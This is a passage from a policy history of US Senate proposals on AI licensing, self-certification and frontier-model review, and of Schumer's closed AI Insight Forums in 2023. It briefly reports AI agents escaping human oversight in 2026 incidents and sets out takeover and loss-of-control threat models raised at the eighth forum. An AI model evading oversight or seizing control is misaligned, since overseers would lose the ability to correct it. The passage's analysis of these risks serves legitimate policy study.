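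Under the liability provisions, the oversight body could act against a company whose system breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognize, and victims could sue. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the legal shield for online platforms, does not apply to AI. It would also ban certain harms outright, including sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child abuse material. The proposal therefore included what each senator most wanted: lawsuits, which Hawley had preferred to agencies in May, and an agency, which Blumenthal had come to support by July.

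The remaining parts covered exports, transparency and consumers. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate the model. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and a public database would list models and serious incidents. Companies that used AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could ask for human review. Generative AI for children would be strictly limited.

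The version that Senator Blumenthal's office published does not mention engineered pathogens or loss of human control, although Blumenthal had raised both when he opened the July hearing. Its section on national security is about keeping technology from other countries. Only the testing requirement could cover catastrophic risk, and only if a later law or regulator decided to test for it.

### What one page left open

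The senators did not define "sophisticated" or set a threshold of computing power or capability, so a company with a model somewhat weaker than GPT-4 could not have known whether it needed a license. They also did not specify whether the license would apply to the company or to each model, or whether a company would need it before training or only before release.

The framework also required companies to have a testing program, but it did not list the dangers to test for, set a standard for passing or specify who would run the tests. The senators did not state when the body could refuse or withdraw a license, or how large the penalties would be. They did not mention open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although Blumenthal had questioned the July witnesses about them. Depending on how some of these gaps were filled, the framework could have produced either a strict permit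 system or a register with considerable paperwork.

CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, also thought that Congress would have to define the key elements of licensing before it could be done properly. It cited news reports that the framework would become the basis of a bill, but Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce a licensing bill in the 118th Congress. Their bill on Section 230, which predated the framework, covered some of what the framework proposed on liability. When Romney's group introduced its own bill in December 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems". The center, an advocacy organization, lobbied for this kind of law and would have noticed an earlier one.

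### Thune and Klobuchar: companies certify themselves

Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Klobuchar introduced S. 3312 on November 15, 2023. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they argued that self-certification would create fewer government bottlenecks than licensing and leave more room for innovation. Unlike the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, their proposal was a complete bill, with definitions, deadlines and fines.

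The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* sorts AI systems by what people use them for. "High-impact" systems make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. "Critical-impact" systems use biometric data to identify people without their consent, help run critical infrastructure or are used in criminal justice. In both cases the use must also pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. The classification does not depend on how much computing goes into a model or whether it could help with a weapon.

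Most duties fall on the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use. The deployer of a high-impact system would send the Commerce Department a transparency report before starting and every year after that. The deployer of a critical-impact system would assess the system's risks at least 30 days before its public release and at least every two years after that. It would have 90 days after completing each assessment to report to the department, so the first report could arrive up to two months after the release. The bill expressly forbids the secretary of commerce from blocking a release because of that report.

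Certification would come later. Commerce would first appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 people and have a year to write a three-year plan. It could issue standards for testing critical-impact systems only after that, and a standard would normally take effect between 180 days and a year after publication. Companies might therefore have waited 18 months or more for the first binding standard. Each deployer would then certify its own compliance, but could not do so if it should have known, with reasonable care, that the certificate was materially false.

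A violation could cost up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction behind it, whichever was greater. The secretary could ban a company from deploying a system only after finding that it had broken the law intentionally. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation of the certification rules. The deployment ban is a severe sanction, but like the others it punishes companies for breaking procedures. A company that honestly reported an alarming risk and met the published standards could still deploy its system.

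The committee's amended text, which the U.S. Senate printed in December 2024, kept this structure. It dropped the word "self" from the heading on self-certification, but companies would still certify themselves. It gave Commerce explicit power to investigate and closed a gap in the high-impact category. The 2023 text had covered systems "specifically developed" for such decisions, which might have excluded a general-purpose chatbot that an employer used to reject applicants. The new text covered systems "specifically deployed" for them.

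In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress but saw significant shortcomings. The provision that came closest to addressing catastrophic risk would require NIST to study how to detect "anomalous behavior" in AI systems and guard against it.

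### Romney's group: a license for extreme risks

On April 16, 2024, Senators Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) wrote to the four senators then drafting the AI roadmap and proposed a framework for regulating AI. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Reed's office, described it as the first congressional framework to deal only with the extreme risks of future AI models. Romney called it a starting point for discussion, and the senators invited public comments until May 17.

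The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. A model would also have to be broadly capable, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Oversight would apply at three points:

- Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing for AI would vet their customers and report big purchases.
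- Developers would notify the overseer before a training run, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and protect the model from theft.
- Before release, the model would undergo an evaluation and the developer would need a license. Licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use.

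The senators did not choose an overseer but offered four options: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body similar to the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks.

Their list of dangers was shorter than Biden's because it left out models that evade human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the control of advanced AI, objected to the omission. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) commended the senators for addressing extreme risks directly but urged them to include systems that people cannot control. It argued that such a system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning users.

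The group did not take this advice. On December 19, 2024, about two weeks before the Congress ended, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced S. 5616. They based it on the April framework, according to *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, from Senator King's office. The bill added radiological threats to the list but still left out loss of control. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) bars the regulator from requiring developers to use its evaluation to test for anything beyond the listed threats.

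The word "license" was also gone, replaced by a power to veto releases. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official, would design a standard evaluation. A developer would run it, send the office the results and notify it of the planned release. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

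The April framework kept a model off the market until it had a license, while the December bill replaced the license with a veto, so a model was legal unless the office acted against it. The bill did not explicitly require developers to wait for the review to end, although the secretary could set timelines by regulation. It also dropped the notice before training and the tiers of release. It was still far stronger than S. 3312, because it let an official stop a model on the evidence of its dangers.

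### One developer under each design

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with about as much computing as GPT-4 and wants to offer it to the public and businesses. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold that Romney's group chose.

| Design | What the developer must do | Who checks | Who can say no |
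|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | Register, obtain a license, maintain testing and incident reporting, disclose facts about the model | The oversight body, through audits | Presumably the oversight body, on grounds yet to be defined |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill (November 2023) | Give information about the model to customers who use it in high-impact or critical-impact systems | The customers, who report to Commerce and certify critical-impact systems | Commerce, after an intentional violation; a court, for breaches of the certification rules |
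| Romney framework (April 2024) | Nothing. Above the threshold: notify before training, build in safeguards, pass an evaluation, obtain a license | The overseer | The overseer, which can also limit who gets access |
| Romney bill (December 2024) | Nothing. Above the threshold: follow security and red-teaming standards, run the official evaluation, submit the results | The Safety Review Office | The head of the office, subject to appeal |

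The line between developer and deployer in the Thune-Klobuchar bill is less clear in practice than in the table. A company that runs its model on its own servers for a police department might also count as a deployer, and would then have to produce the risk assessment and the certificate.

Suppose the company's own tests show that the model gives an amateur real help in making a pathogen. Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the oversight body could learn of this in an audit, but its power to refuse a license for that reason would depend on rules that nobody had written. The company could release the model under the Thune-Klobuchar bill, because making pathogens is not among the uses that trigger a duty, and under either Romney design, because the model is too small to be covered.

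If the company trained a successor with more than five times the computing, the December bill would apply, and the office could prohibit the release on this evidence alone. No company is known to have had such a model when Romney's group introduced the bill. The first that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The senators intended this, since Reed's office described the covered models as "still yet to be developed". Covering only future models made the bill easier to defend against the charge of hampering industry, but it also meant that a smaller model would escape review however dangerous it was. Altman had acknowledged in 2023 that any such threshold needs regular updating.

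### The case for licensing and the objections

The main argument for licensing is that penalties come only after a catastrophe, while a permit is granted or refused when the harm can still be prevented. Licensing also takes the decision to proceed away from the developer, which has spent heavily on the model and loses money with every week of delay. Reporting rules such as those in Biden's executive order leave that decision with the developer.

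Critics said that licensing would protect the companies that already had a license. Microsoft can easily absorb audits, legal fees and months of waiting, which may put a startup out of business. Altman's support for the idea fed this suspicion. Supporters usually reply that a high threshold would spare startups, since any company that can pay for 10<sup>26</sup> operations can also pay for an evaluation. Romney's group also wrote into its bill that new requirements should not keep out new entrants. The threshold argument works for now but weakens as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projected from current trends that around 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The Romney bill would have required the secretary to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but Congress would have had to enact them. The argument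 does little to defend the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, under which even a small maker of facial recognition software would have needed a license.

Open-weight models raise a more difficult conflict. Because nobody can recall them once they are released, a cautious regulator might refuse them all, and universities and small companies that build on free models would lose them. Romney's April framework offered a reasonable compromise, with tiers that would have allowed open release of models that tested as low-risk. The December bill dropped the tiers and treated publishing a model's weights like any other deployment. Neither version could do much about a foreign laboratory that posts its weights online. Supporters of licensing can answer that export controls on chips, which Blumenthal and Hawley also proposed, slow such laboratories down, but this is only a partial answer.

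On the evidence of 2023, the most serious objection is that the tests were immature. Amodei had warned that regulation without good measurement would be a rubber stamp. A bad test can hold back a harmless model, or clear a dangerous one and give the public false reassurance that the government has approved it. Under the Romney bill, the office would first have established a baseline, meaning how well a person could create such a threat without the model, and the evaluation would then have tested whether the model increased that ability. That is the right comparison, but it is hard to carry out for pathogens, because testers cannot let volunteers make one and have to judge from safer substitutes. Supporters can reply that regulators and companies learn to test by having to do it, and that the bill gave the office a year to design the first evaluation. But the developer would have run the evaluation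 itself, and although the office could ask for more material, the bill did not require an independent tester.

Finally, a new licensing body might duplicate existing regulators, as IBM warned in May 2023. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical software, and bank regulators already supervise lending. This objection is strong against the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, whose oversight body would have dealt with privacy, civil rights, children, employment and facial recognition. It is much weaker against the Romney designs. The April framework justified the option of a new agency by arguing that frontier models pose novel risks that do not fit neatly within existing jurisdictions, and no existing agency was responsible for checking whether a chatbot could help with a nerve agent. A narrow license avoids most of the overlap, but, as MIRI pointed out, a regulator confined to a list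 of weapons cannot act on a danger outside it.

### Altman's reversal and a bill on risk evaluation

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Two years after proposing a licensing agency, he said that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the United States, and he favored a single, light-touch federal approach. Politically, this was a reversal, and supporters of licensing lost their best-known ally in the industry. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, however, because his 2023 proposal had applied only above a threshold of capabilities.

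Hawley and Blumenthal instead introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, which reused the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of models above it would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets. A company that deployed a covered model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would assess the likelihood of loss of control and of misuse by adversaries, and the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

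The bill was much more specific about catastrophic risk than the senators' 2023 framework, but it would have given the government less power. Developers would have had to take part in the program to deploy a model, but they would not have had to pass a test, so a model that did badly could still have gone on sale. The program would have given the government evidence for a future licensing law without creating one, which was a sensible answer to the objection that tests were immature. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

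### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft concentrated on model safety and the effects of AI on work, and that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, a provision for which Trahan had already faced significant criticism.

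On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described duties that grew with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors wanted national standards to replace differing state rules. The bill was not a licensing law, but Obernolte said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". That phrase did not appear in the page Blumenthal and Hawley had published three years earlier.

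Pressure for stronger rules grew after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They did not ask for licensing by name. One of the two leaders was Thune, by then majority leader, whose bill had relied on companies to certify themselves.

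Congress still moved slowly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. In the same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious proposals on frontier models that existed by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, where Romney's group had proposed putting its Safety Review Office. The regulator would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft.

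The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is the only one of the three proposals that would create a full licensing regime. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues said this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

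The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes beyond anything the Senate considered in 2023 and 2024. Maloy was its only Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals had become law.

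## The closed AI Insight Forums of autumn 2023

Between Blumenthal and Hawley's first and second hearings, Schumer proposed a different way to prepare AI legislation. In a speech at a Washington think tank on June 21, 2023, he presented a list of aims called the SAFE Innovation framework and announced the AI Insight Forums, where senators would hear from invited experts. He ran the forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four formed the AI Working Group.

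### The SAFE Innovation framework

Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, called innovation the "north star" of AI policy. He treated safety largely as a condition for it, because he thought that public distrust could slow AI or stop it altogether. The letters of SAFE stand for four kinds of safeguard:

- Security meant keeping advanced AI from foreign adversaries and criminal groups, and protecting workers whose jobs it threatened.
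- Accountability meant preventing companies from tracking children, exploiting people with addictions or making biased hiring decisions. It also meant credit and payment for artists and inventors.
- Foundations meant democracy, and above all elections, which Schumer thought AI could discredit as early as 2024.
- Explainability meant that companies would have to tell users, in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer, without revealing trade secrets.

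Schumer named "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among AI's real dangers and warned of extreme dangers if hostile states or domestic groups obtained it. But none of the four safeguards dealt directly with loss of human control, and he proposed no regulator, test or threshold. He mostly asked questions, such as how much the government should spend and how to balance private AI systems against open ones, and he wanted the forums to help answer them.

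Senators at a hearing each question witnesses for five minutes, often on unrelated subjects. Schumer said AI would have changed by the time Congress acted on what it learned that way. He wanted experts who disagreed to debate in one room and do "years of work in a matter of months". In *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024), Young similarly complained that hearings often kept members from going deeply into an issue.

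Schumer called the committees the "key drivers" of AI policy and did not intend to bypass them. The week before, he had asked their chairs to look for bipartisan work. The forums could not amend or approve a bill, so anything the participants agreed on would still need a willing chair, a markup and, in practice, 60 votes on the Senate floor.

### Format and participants

The topics below follow *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the roadmap the Senate working group published five months after the last forum. The attendance figures come from Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), the fullest public record of the series.

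| Forum | Date in 2023 | Topic | Invited participants | Senators recorded besides the four hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Inaugural forum | 22 | More than 65, including the hosts |
| 2 | October 24 | Supporting innovation | 21 | No full list |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 | No list |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses | 16 | No list |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 at one or both of the day's forums |
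| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | See forum 5 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | 5 |
| 8 | December 6 | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 | 2 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 | 5 |

The four hosts moderated the forums. All senators and relevant staff could attend, but the hosts excluded cameras and the press. At the first forum, senators other than the hosts could not ask questions. The first forum had about six hours, the second took three, and some later ones took two. Participants at the eighth forum could submit a written statement of up to five pages. Schumer's office published 15 of these statements, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but the discussion has no public transcript.

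About 60% of the participants at the first forum were well-known figures from large technology companies. Later sessions were more mixed. Of the 108 participants in the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, 14 from universities and nearly 40 from civil society, a category that included think tanks, labor unions and civil rights groups. By the end of the seventh forum, 13 of the 127 participants had come from unions. At the eighth, seven of the 17 came from companies or investment firms, four from universities, and six from research groups, other nonprofits and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The ninth was again heavily weighted toward industry.

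### A show of hands

The first forum brought Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Bill Gates together with labor and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. "Every single person raised their hands," he told reporters afterward (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*).

The vote had some political value because the heads of several of the largest technology companies had rejected, in front of most of the Senate, the position that government should leave AI alone. Schumer reminded participants of this at the second forum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that the vote had established a baseline and that the remaining question was what to regulate and how.

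Those questions had also divided the witnesses before Blumenthal's subcommittee. A "role" could mean a licensing agency, voluntary standards or the enforcement of existing law. According to Miller, the greatest tension in the room was over how to act, with some participants asking for a new agency and others preferring to work through existing bodies such as NIST. IBM and Nvidia, whose witnesses had preferred rules for particular uses of AI, both had representatives there who could raise a hand without changing their company's position.

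Schumer reported a second area of agreement, on public support for what he called "transformational innovation", such as new cures and stronger defenses. One participant estimated that this would require $32 billion. Schumer said that government was perhaps needed even more for "sustainable innovation", his term for guardrails against bias, job losses and "doomsday scenarios", but the discussion produced nothing as specific for these. Several senators feared that the forum would lead nowhere. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said that she had learned a lot.

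Spending was again prominent at the second forum. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr attended, as did Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who had helped write the pause letter. The industry participants concentrated on money for research. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said this seemed to appeal to Schumer, who thought of the forums as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act. Schumer, the majority leader, had helped pass that 2022 law, which subsidized chip factories and authorized research, so it was a natural model for him. But a law that pays companies is easier to get through Congress than one that restricts them.

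The November forums dealt mostly with harms that had already appeared or seemed close. Nurses' leaders and other union officials asked for a say in how employers use AI. Civil rights lawyers warned that cloned voices could keep Black voters from the polls. Actors and film studios disagreed over protection for digital copies of performers. Participants agreed more about privacy, and most of those at the sixth forum wanted any AI law to cover it. Young said before the seventh forum that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. Some of this agreement probably came from the format, since nobody had to accept or reject the text of a bill.

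### The "doomsday" forum

The eighth forum was the only one devoted mainly to catastrophic risk. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen and whether it could surpass the smartest humans. He said the forum's purpose was to consider "what guardrails, if any," would prevent long-term harm. He and Young led the first hour, on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led the second, on solutions.

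Schumer began by giving each participant up to 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)". AI researchers commonly use p(doom) as shorthand for the probability that advanced AI leads to disaster, and p(hope) is its optimistic counterpart. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that the answers varied widely and that some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but would not give his own number.

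Malo Bourgon, chief executive of MIRI, gave a double-digit probability. He told Miller the exact number hardly mattered, because a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette were all unacceptable odds. Stuart Russell, who had testified in July, rejected the question. He said the outcome depended on what people decided to do, so it was wrong to treat it like a weather forecast. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, placed the risk in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven dangers.

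Russell also said that a number of people had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they coincided "almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest in the matter". He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them. If he described the pattern correctly, it is a good reason to discount those answers, but it doesn't show that they were wrong or insincere. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is also more likely to invest in AI. Because the forum was closed, outsiders can't check who gave which number.

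The written statements are better evidence of what the senators heard, and they contain three quite different views of what Congress should do.

Bourgon, Russell and Yoshua Bengio wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, said that existing systems posed no existential threat, but that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI with current knowledge was human extinction. He said that developers "grow" such systems instead of designing them and do not understand why the systems behave as they do. He asked for an office with the power to license frontier development. Until it existed, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report to the new AI Safety Institute, which could halt development in a national security emergency. He also proposed a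 registry of advanced AI chips and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, argued that a company should have to demonstrate that a potentially catastrophic system is safe before fully training and deploying it, as a drug company does before selling a drug. He argued that companies would have less reason to invest in safety if the government had to find the danger itself. He also wanted a regulator, rather than a chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could become open source, and he wanted the regulator to be able to trigger an off-switch. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, agreed that developers should bear the burden of proof but admitted that "safe" was too vague to be a legal standard. As in July, he suggested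 starting with a few behaviors that developers would have to rule out.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Omaar took the risk seriously enough to prepare for it but did not ask for binding rules. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) described Anthropic's voluntary policy, which sets stricter safety and security standards for more dangerous models and requires a pause in training if the company cannot meet them. He called such policies a possible prototype for later regulation, but did not repeat there Amodei's July request that the Senate make safety tests mandatory.

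Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, objected to talk of "God-like AI", which she compared to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She still thought policymakers should take the risk into account. Since experts disagreed and legislators could not tell who was right, she proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would define artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it and prepare a plan for its arrival, with companies taking part voluntarily. The collider comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists could assess the black hole risk using well-tested theories, while Omaar herself described research on AI safety as nascent. Her institute would also do little to address Bourgon's fear, since it would warn of artificial general intelligence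 only once it existed.

Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed regulating the models themselves. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) compared regulating AI by computing power to regulating electric motors by horsepower. He wrote that a small motor can run a dangerous medical device just as a large one can, so the law should cover applications.

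Ng also estimated the risk of extinction from an AI takeover within a century. He gave a chance of 1 in 1,000 that a leading system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, 1 in 100 that other systems would fail to stop it, and 1 in 100 that it would gain the means. The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng presented the calculation as an illustration with debatable assumptions, and it is useful for showing where people disagree. But he based the first number partly on the good behavior of existing systems, while the dispute was about much stronger ones. A system capable enough to gain the means of killing everyone would presumably also be harder to detect, so the last two numbers may both be far too low for such systems.

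In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) listed "AI doomerism" first among the greatest technological risks. He argued that large companies would exploit licensing to shut out startups, that open-source software is safer because many people inspect it, and that heavy regulation would hand leadership to China. He also said that the industry had recently solved the "black box" problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. Kaplan's statement for the same forum contradicts this, since he wrote that Anthropic was still working out how to reverse engineer its models, a problem he called very difficult.

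Ng and Casado both suggested in their written statements that large companies had something to gain from fear of AI. At the forum, participants discussed whether alarm about AI was sincere or a means to regulatory capture, and attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the capture theory. That is hard to reconcile with the two statements, and without a transcript it is unclear how hard Ng and Casado pressed the point. Even if the alarm was sincere, regulatory capture would remain an objection to licensing, because sincere people can still write rules that protect large companies.

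Bourgon and Ng disagreed about almost everything, but both asked for more public money to study the risks, including money for NIST. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) also included research among four points on which he thought everyone could agree. The others were that AI has both good and harmful uses, that open-source developers could help with safety under the right conditions, and that Congress must create and enforce guardrails. The last point was firmer than his "if any" two hours earlier, but he did not mention licensing, mandatory tests or a regulator.

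Schumer said afterward that some participants had been less alarmed than he expected. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* described a clear divide among the panelists. Young told the Examiner that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a way to measure them.

The record of the eighth forum lists only two senators besides the hosts, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats. Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Senators Convene AI Forums* (2023) names the same two. The list does not include Blumenthal, Hawley, or any of the four senators who proposed a license for extreme risks the following April. Attendance is an imperfect measure of interest, because senators rely on their staff for this kind of work, and more staff and guests came than usual. Still, most of the Senate had attended the September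 forum with Musk and Zuckerberg.

### National security and China

The ninth forum began at 3 p.m. the same day. Its participants included Alex Karp of Palantir, the heads of the defense companies Anduril and Shield AI, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. By Miller's count, Schumer referred to China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. He then put the first questions to Schmidt. Schmidt and most of the technology executives asked for more government funding, and many wanted the Pentagon to become a better customer for their products. Karp told Axios that AI should account for 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

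Three of the 21 participants came from civil liberties groups or a union. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said that enforceable safeguards for civil rights had "barely taken shape" in national security. His organization and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, objected that Congress and the president kept exempting military and intelligence agencies from AI rules. Matthew Biggs, president of an engineers' union, asked for strict oversight of the billions that the companies wanted. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, said the participants discussed how to expand military AI as quickly as the armed forces could do so responsibly, and she did not think the others were careless.

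That morning, Schumer had raised a difficulty for regulation by asking whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of artificial general intelligence. In the afternoon, competition became an argument for spending. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) listed as areas of consensus the military value of American leadership, "robust investments" in the defense AI industry, and the need to consider China in any discussion of AI and national security. Miller's list of the issues discussed does not include engineered pathogens or loss of control.

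The defense executives also had a simpler request for Congress than Bourgon or Bengio did, because a licensing office had no equivalent of the annual defense bill or the armed services committees. The committees published the final text of that year's bill the following day, with several provisions on AI. Rounds said that Congress would have to make AI part of the bill's focus every year.

### The dispute over closed doors

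Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum and called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing legislation. She also asked why the organizers had excluded even the press. Other critics complained that the organizers had "muzzled" senators by allowing no questions. Civil society groups worried about corporate influence, and some journalists described the event as scripted theater. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a center on responsible AI at New York University, was unhappy that the most visible forum had been the least balanced but glad that later ones included a wider range of people.

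The organizers replied that privacy made for better conversation. The four hosts wrote in their roadmap that they had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge one another. Young likewise said that the conversation was better without cameras. Schumer had promised to invite skeptics, and he opened the first forum by calling its participants a "very balanced group" (*Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*).

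The later guest lists support part of this defense. Unions, civil rights groups and academic critics of the industry took part, and several described the discussions as constructive. But a freer format favored those who talked most. People at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the speaking time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the same session, said she had no chance to speak again about bias in banking.

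Because the forums were closed, the public also lacks a reliable record of them. Blumenthal's hearings produced sworn testimony that anyone can compare with a company's later actions. The public record of the forums consists of prepared statements, the hosts' summaries and whatever participants chose to tell reporters. People could hold Altman's exact words about licensing in May 2023 against him two years later, but they could not do the same to a forum participant who gave a p(doom) of zero.

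### Faster or slower?

Supporters of the forums could point to legislative activity. Fortune (2023) called the series a rare case of bipartisan agreement and productivity. In October, the four hosts introduced a bill that would have paid people to find flaws in AI systems and required reports on AI in finance and defense. By December, Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind. Schumer promised legislation in months rather than years, with elections among his priorities, and wanted committees to start writing bills in early 2024. Other work continued alongside the forums. Three Senate committees held hearings on AI in the week of the first forum, and Thune and Klobuchar introduced their bill between the sixth and the seventh.

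Yet none of this brought a law on frontier models closer to a vote. Rounds would not name the bills, because he thought committees would be slower to accept them if the working group claimed them. "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in," he said on December 6, almost six months after Schumer had asked the chairs to begin. Schumer had called the task of drafting a comprehensive law "exceedingly ambitious" in June, and he used the same words when the last forum closed. When he announced the end of the forums, nearly half of the two-year Congress had passed and an election year was about to begin. Hawley had complained in July that the leaders of both parties were not acting, and more consultation did not resolve that complaint.

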